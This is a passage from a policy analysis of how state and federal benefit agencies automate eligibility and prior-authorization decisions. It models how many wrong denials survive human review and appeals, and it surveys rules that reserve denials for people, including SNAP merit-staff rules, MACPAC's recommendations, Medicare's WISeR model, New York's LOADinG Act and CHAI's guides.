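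Nevada's design has one strength if the referee who signs the ruling also held the hearing. That referee has heard the witnesses and probably has a view of the case before seeing the draft. A caseworker who sees only "income exceeds limit" has no comparable knowledge of the case. The advantage would be greater if referees wrote down their conclusion before opening the draft, and smaller if the department assigned drafts to whichever referee was free.

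The department also has less reason to hurry than it did originally. Driscoll puts the backlog at more than 10,000 appeals in summer 2024, but The Nevada Independent reports that it had subsided by March 2026. The department could give referees more time on complicated cases while it finds out how many bad drafts they catch.

### How many wrong denials survive review

The number of wrong denials that get past reviewers depends on how many the system proposes, what share of cases a person reviews, and what share of the errors in those cases the person catches:

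wrong denials issued = proposed denials × error rate × (1 − share reviewed × catch rate)

Suppose software proposes 10,000 denials, 1,000 of them wrong, and staff review 80% of the cases, including 800 of the wrong denials. The Los Angeles caseworkers got 18.5% of questions right after a wrong suggestion. If reviewers catch wrong denials at the same rate, they catch 148. The other 852 wrong denials go out, including the 200 that staff didn't review.

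The table gives the number that go out under other assumptions. The 50% and 90% catch rates are hypothetical.

| Share of cases reviewed | Catch rate 18.5% | Catch rate 50% | Catch rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 908 | 750 | 550 |
| 80% | 852 | 600 | 280 |
| 100% | 815 | 500 | 100 |

When reviewers catch few errors, having them review more cases prevents few wrong denials. At the lowest catch rate, reviewing all cases instead of 80% adds 2,000 files to read and prevents 37 wrong denials. Raising the catch rate to 50% while still reviewing 80% of cases prevents 252. Halving the software's error rate prevents 426, even if the reviewers get no better. An agency with a fixed budget should find out its catch rate before it hires people to review more cases.

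The calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly across cases, but they rarely are. Review will catch more errors than the formula predicts if the agency sends its doubtful cases to staff and most of the errors are among them, and fewer if the errors are in cases that look simple. The catch rate also varies with the type of error. A caseworker may well notice that a payslip belongs to somebody else, but the ordinary screen did not show staff that disability markers were missing in Tennessee, so they probably caught almost none of those errors.

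The 18.5% figure comes from asking difficult questions of people who do not decide claims, so it is not a forecast for any state. Trained eligibility workers with the documents in front of them should do better, but a state would have to measure how much better.

### Why appeals miss most of the errors

An appeal can correct a wrong denial only if somebody files it. Agencies often point to the right to appeal as the final safeguard, but if 6% of the people wrongly denied appeal, appeals can correct at most 6% of the errors.

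California's experience during the pandemic suggests such a low figure is realistic. Workers appealed roughly 6% of the state's disqualifications over unanswered requests for information and won 78% of those appeals. In Michigan, appeals had resolved only about 7% of the MiDAS fraud findings before the state reviewed the rest.

At California's appeal and reversal rates, the 852 wrong denials in the example would lead to 51 appeals and 40 reversals, leaving 812 people without benefits they should have had.

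| Share who appeal | Appeals | Reversals at 78% | Wrong denials left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 51 | 40 | 812 |
| 30% | 256 | 199 | 653 |
| 60% | 511 | 399 | 453 |

People who were wrongly denied may have appealed at a higher rate than 6%, because some of the disqualified claims in California were fraudulent and the criminals who filed them had little reason to appeal. Even if 30% of wrongly denied people appealed, more than three-quarters of the errors in the example would remain.

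Eligible people might not appeal because the notice is unclear, the deadline has passed or applying again seems quicker. The number of reversals is therefore a poor guide to a system's accuracy, as in Michigan's warrant cases. If 852 of an agency's 10,000 denials were wrong and hearings reversed 40, the agency could still say that hearings overturned only 0.4% of its decisions.

Nevada's tool is used at this last stage. It drafts decisions in cases brought by the few people who have managed to dispute an earlier one. If a referee signs a wrong draft against one of them, the next step is a further appeal, which may end up in court, and even fewer people will get that far.

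## Rules that reserve denials for people

Since few people appeal, agencies should ideally catch wrong denials before issuing them. Some agencies and health plans try to do this by letting software approve claims but allowing only a person to deny them. The rules engine approves a claim at once if it finds that the person qualifies, and sends the case to a caseworker if it finds that they don't or can't tell.

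There are good reasons to treat denials differently from approvals. A denial is harder to get right because, as in Tennessee, it requires ruling out every eligibility category. A wrong approval costs the state money, some of which it may recover, while a wrong denial can leave someone without food or medicine for months.

The design also frees staff time. Suppose staff have 100,000 minutes a month for 10,000 applications, or ten minutes each. If software approves 6,000 of them, staff have 25 minutes for each of the other 4,000.

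The main drawback of these rules is that software that approves claims from old wage data will overpay some people. In SNAP, states will soon have to pay for high payment error rates but not for wrongful denials, which gives them a financial reason to prefer the opposite design, where software can deny claims and people must approve them.

### Merit staff in food aid

Federal SNAP law reserves both approvals and denials for people. Merit staff must interview applicants, decide whether a household qualifies and for how much, and make any change to a case that could affect eligibility or the benefit amount. The Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024) explains which tasks states may give to contractors and other non-merit workers.

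| Who may do the work | Examples |
|---|---|
| Non-merit workers, if the state notifies USDA | Scan documents, run data matches without contacting the household, tell a caller why the agency denied a case |
| Non-merit workers, if USDA also approves | Help with an application, reschedule an interview, join a call with a landlord to confirm the rent |
| Merit staff only | Interview applicants, determine eligibility, process appeals, act on reported changes |

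The rules distinguish between closely related tasks. A contractor may tell a caller that two payslips are missing but may not decide that the file is complete. Contractors may also reschedule interviews, but they may not issue notices of missed interviews.

The Food and Nutrition Service adopted these limits after some states used private contractors and the programme had what the agency calls "systemic failures". Cases passed between too many workers, many of whom did not know the programme well enough. The agency does not name the states, but Indiana's call centres fit the description.

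A state that breaks the rule can lose the federal share of the cost, though that share was halved in October 2026.

The merit-staff rule controls who employs the decision-maker but sets no minimum for what that person must examine. A merit worker could sign 120 drafted denials in a day and still comply. The rule also did not stop Missouri's eligibility system from denying applications on day 30 when no interview had taken place.

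The rule may change. In March 2025 the federal Office of Personnel Management advised states that they could choose their own staffing methods unless another law required a specific one. USDA is reviewing how that advice fits with the SNAP statute, according to the Food and Nutrition Service memo *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (May 2026). USDA has also invited states to propose demonstration projects that use non-merit staff for certification, the process of deciding who gets SNAP. In such a project, a contractor's employee could deny a claim, but the memo does not mention software.

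### USDA's memo on bots and AI

The USDA Food and Nutrition Service set out its approach to automation in the February 2025 memo that describes Texas's death-match bot. The agency distinguished bots, which follow fixed rules without discretion, from AI, which makes predictions, recommendations or decisions.

If a state uses a bot for work that its eligibility system or non-merit staff already do, it only has to notify USDA, and must do so at least 120 days before a major change. The memo lists 13 tools that USDA had accepted on this basis, ranging from chatbots to software that finishes a case.

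| What the tool does | Examples |
|---|---|
| Answers questions | Chatbots and phone agents in Kentucky, Massachusetts and Ohio |
| Prepares a case | Arizona's phone agent records answers to periodic reports; Kentucky's software scans documents; New Mexico's bots fill in case data |
| Flags a case for merit staff | Georgia's phone agents flag reported changes, and its renewal bot flags mismatches |
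| Completes a step in a case | Bots in Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico process periodic reports with no changes; Texas's bot sends notices ending the benefits of people listed as dead |

The bots in Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico follow the asymmetric design and leave to a merit worker any report that is incomplete or shows a change. Texas's bot does the opposite and acts only to end benefits. USDA accepted it, so the memo cannot be read as a ban on automated denials.

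States need USDA's approval before they use AI or other advanced automation, unless the memo lists it as needing only notice. The approval requirement expressly covers software that flags case records for review beyond the standard process. The SNAP tools in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia seem to fit that description, even though caseworkers make the decisions.

To get approval, a state must explain how the tool will affect access to SNAP, the work of merit staff, and privacy and security. It must also describe how it will limit bias, monitor the tool's accuracy, and audit individual actions "in support of an appeal". The audits could help someone like the waiter whose application failed after a flag, but only if he learned about the flag.

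A state whose plan conflicts with the SNAP statute needs a demonstration project, which must include a robust evaluation and add no federal cost. Letting AI make final eligibility decisions would probably require one, because the statute reserves those decisions for merit staff. The memo is only guidance, but the statute and regulations it interprets have the force of law.

### Medicaid eligibility and unemployment claims

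The data a state already holds can be enough to renew someone's Medicaid coverage but not to end it. If the data suggest that the person no longer qualifies, the state must first ask them for more information.

This rule does not expressly require a person to decide the case. If the state asks for information and records no reply, its software can end the coverage. Medicaid law requires merit staffing, and a state may delegate eligibility decisions only to government agencies that hire on merit. But as with SNAP, these staffing rules do not settle what the agency's software may do.

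Federal unemployment law is similarly general. To receive federal money for administration, a state must employ merit staff, use methods that are reasonably likely to pay benefits in full when due, and offer a fair hearing. The law does not expressly ban automated denials, and states routinely use software to calculate whether a worker earned enough to qualify.

This gap mattered in Michigan, where the unemployment agency told federal officials it had found no rule against automatic fraud findings. The state later passed a more explicit law against fraud findings based only on computer-identified discrepancies, but that law does not cover ordinary denials.

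### Approving medical treatment

Rules that reserve denials for people are most common in prior authorization, in which a doctor must get the insurer's approval before providing certain care. The patient's eligibility for coverage has already been decided, and the insurer is usually deciding whether the treatment is medically necessary.

*Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, draws on interviews with states, managed care plans (private insurers that states pay to cover Medicaid members), vendors, doctors' representatives and patients' advocates. All the states and plans interviewed used some automation, most often fixed rules based on clinical criteria. Some let software approve requests without human review. They told the commission that their software never denied care as medically unnecessary and instead referred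 doubtful requests to a clinician.

One state automated denials for administrative reasons, such as an incomplete request. The doctor receives an explanation of what was wrong and an invitation to submit a new request. A medical office with billing staff can probably manage this, but the same design would be much harder on a person who has to find out which payslip is missing.

The finding that people review denials comes from what states and plans told the interviewers. MACPAC found that no state it interviewed routinely monitored how plans used automation, and that a state might notice a plan's new tool only if denial rates changed. An advocate described a coding error in one state's algorithm that had led to large numbers of people being denied care. No study has compared wrongful denials with and without automation.

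Federal rules do not address automation in Medicaid prior authorization expressly. In managed care, "an individual" with appropriate expertise must make any decision to refuse or reduce a service, which implies a human. States that pay doctors directly, an arrangement called fee-for-service, have no equivalent federal rule. In May 2026 the commission voted 17 to 0 for four recommendations:

- CMS should clarify that in managed care a qualified person must review and authorize every denial or reduction based on medical necessity, and that automated tools may not make these decisions alone.
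- CMS should extend the requirement for a qualified person to fee-for-service Medicaid.
- CMS should explain how states can use their existing reviews and reports to oversee plans' automation.
- States should require plans to disclose their use of automation, including how they test it.

These recommendations do not bind CMS or the states. The first two also cover only medical necessity, so they would leave out automated administrative denials and all decisions about who qualifies for Medicaid.

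By December 2025, seven states had laws on automation in prior authorization, mostly aimed at commercial insurers. MACPAC counts six that require a person to review every denial: Arizona, California, Illinois, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas. But in its own summary, MACPAC describes the Illinois law as requiring a clinician to review appeals of automated denials, which suggests that software may issue the original denial. Texas's law clearly bars automated systems from making adverse decisions about medical necessity or coverage.

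#### Medicare's WISeR model

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled people, is testing a version of this design. In January 2026 CMS launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes and some knee surgery. A licensed clinician must make any final decision that a request does not meet Medicare's coverage rules.

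WISeR therefore expressly requires a person to decide denials, as MACPAC wants for Medicaid. But CMS pays the companies a share of the spending that their reviews avert, so they have a financial interest in each refusal, even when a clinician applies the rules correctly. CMS adjusts the payments for quality and lets doctors resubmit requests, which should limit the effect of this incentive. Still, requiring a person to decide offers less protection if that person's employer earns more from denials.

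In 2024, Medicare also issued guidance for Medicare Advantage, its private insurance option. Insurers may use algorithms to help make a decision, but they must base the decision on the individual patient's circumstances. One insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022 as it introduced automation, though other changes could have contributed.

### New York's requirement for human review

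New York passed the broadest state rule on human review of agency decisions but repealed it before it took effect. The New York State Senate's *LOADinG Act* (2023), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, barred state agencies from using automated systems in delivering public assistance without "meaningful human review". Reviewers had to be trained in the system, understand its limits, and have authority to approve, deny or change any decision.

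The act covered fixed rules as well as machine learning, so it would have applied to an ordinary rules engine. It also covered approvals, which would have made it harder to automate them while reserving denials for people. Its definition of public assistance left out federal programmes, even if the state ran them, which seems to exclude SNAP and Medicaid. But the act also covered any system that affected a person's legal rights or had a material impact on their welfare, and a court might have read those clauses to include both programmes.

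The legislature removed the requirement in February 2025, ten months before it was due to begin. *New York's LOADinG Act*, an analysis by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that a second law restored a weaker form in December 2025 and that another amendment repealed it in February 2026. Agencies never had to comply with either version.

New York kept its protections for public employees. Until July 2028, its agencies may not transfer to an AI system duties that their employees now perform. The amendment published by the New York State Senate (2026) extended this ban to counties, whose staff handle many benefit cases. The Manhattan Institute argues that the ban will prevent almost all productivity gains from AI.

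The ban might have a useful side effect for claimants, since a county could not let a machine-learning tool take over denials from a caseworker. The tool could not take over approvals either. But the definition of AI in the text published by the New York State Senate (2025) excludes basic automation and fixed if-then rules. The ban therefore probably allows the kind of software behind most of the known mass denials, and it is narrower than the Manhattan Institute suggests.

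The public inventory of AI systems, which replaced the original rules, has the same exclusion, so even a complete list could omit an eligibility system that denies people by fixed rules. In the first inventory, 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported 19 programs, according to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026). That inventory left out chatbots that at least seven county social services departments were using, and the state's technology director admitted that the list was probably too short. The next inventory is due on 30 December 2026.

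### The Coalition for Health AI's guides

The most detailed proposal for Medicaid eligibility comes from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group that published two voluntary guides in 2026 to help states prepare for the new work requirements. Experts from more than 40 health organisations contributed, and the project's leaders included community health centres and Centene, a large Medicaid insurer, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Offers Guides for Responsible AI Use in Medicaid Eligibility*.

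One guide covers new applicants, and the other, CHAI's *Use Case Best Practice Guide*, covers people already enrolled. The CHAI guide recommends that states prohibit fully automated denials and terminations in their contracts with vendors. A reviewer should see the underlying information, have authority to override the software, and record the reasons for the decision. If the evidence clearly shows that someone is exempt from the work requirement, the software can send the case for streamlined approval.

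The guide also opposes denial by default when data are missing or contradictory. Suppose a house cleaner with private clients comes up for renewal in July 2027. The state's wage data show no earnings, and she has not answered a letter. An eligibility system that treats the blank field as a failure to work would end her coverage. Under CHAI's approach, the system would pause, ask her to clarify, or send the case to a caseworker. The caseworker might find medical records suggesting she is too frail to work, which could exempt her.

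But the pause is temporary, and the state must end the person's coverage if they have not shown within the 30-day limit that they comply or are exempt. A caseworker can look for evidence that the software missed, but cannot waive the requirement if there is none. The guide is most useful before the deadline, when staff still have time to find the evidence or reach the person.

### Problems with the asymmetric design

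#### Delay

If only a person may deny benefits, a case may have to wait until a caseworker is free. If 4,000 cases a month need a caseworker and staff can finish only 3,500, then after six months 3,000 people will be waiting. The agency will not have denied any of them, but the new applicants among them will have no benefits while they wait.

The harm from a delay in human review depends on whether benefits continue in the meantime. A Medicaid member whose renewal is late generally keeps coverage until the state decides, but a SNAP household's benefits end when its approval period runs out unless the agency has renewed them. A rule that prevents software from issuing a denial does little for that household if its benefits stop anyway. Such rules work better when staff have deadlines and, where the law allows, benefits continue by default.

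#### Rubber-stamping

The rule also depends on reviewers noticing mistakes, and the experiment with Los Angeles caseworkers gives reason to doubt that they do. MACPAC acknowledges that reviewers may be careless, or that the way software presents a request may bias them towards agreeing. It still expects experts to correct wrong denials, but does not recommend measuring how often they do.

CHAI is more specific than USDA about what a reviewer needs, but neither sets a minimum time for review or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Without such a standard, a state could comply by having a person approve each denial with little or no scrutiny. A state could add one to its own rules.

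#### Too few staff

States that struggle to answer the phone will also struggle to review every denial, especially now that they pay more of SNAP's administrative costs. Staff can use the time saved by automatic approvals to do some of these reviews. But SNAP's merit-staff rule requires people to decide easy approvals too, so states can't save as much time there as in Medicaid.

A state can also reduce the number of cases that need review, for example by fixing a data feed that produces false mismatches. CHAI recommends sorting the queue by urgency and testing whether call centres can handle the demand before a system goes statewide. These steps are more likely to help than requiring review of every denial without adding staff.

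#### Denials that follow from undisputed facts

In some cases a caseworker has little to add. If a single man applies for SNAP and correctly reports earning $9,000 a month, a caseworker will reach the same result as the software. Reviewing his case takes time the caseworker could spend on someone with a missing payslip, who needs it more.

An exception for undisputed facts is reasonable, but agencies have been too quick to treat facts as undisputed. Michigan treated a failure to respond as an admission of fraud, and in Tennessee a person's eligibility in one category could be overlooked because their income exceeded the limit for another.

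A safer exception would apply only if the claimant had confirmed the decisive fact and no other category or exemption could change the result. The agency would still have to send a notice and offer a hearing. Before denying the man who reported $9,000, the software could ask him to confirm the figure. If he had meant to type $900, he could correct it before anyone had to review the case.
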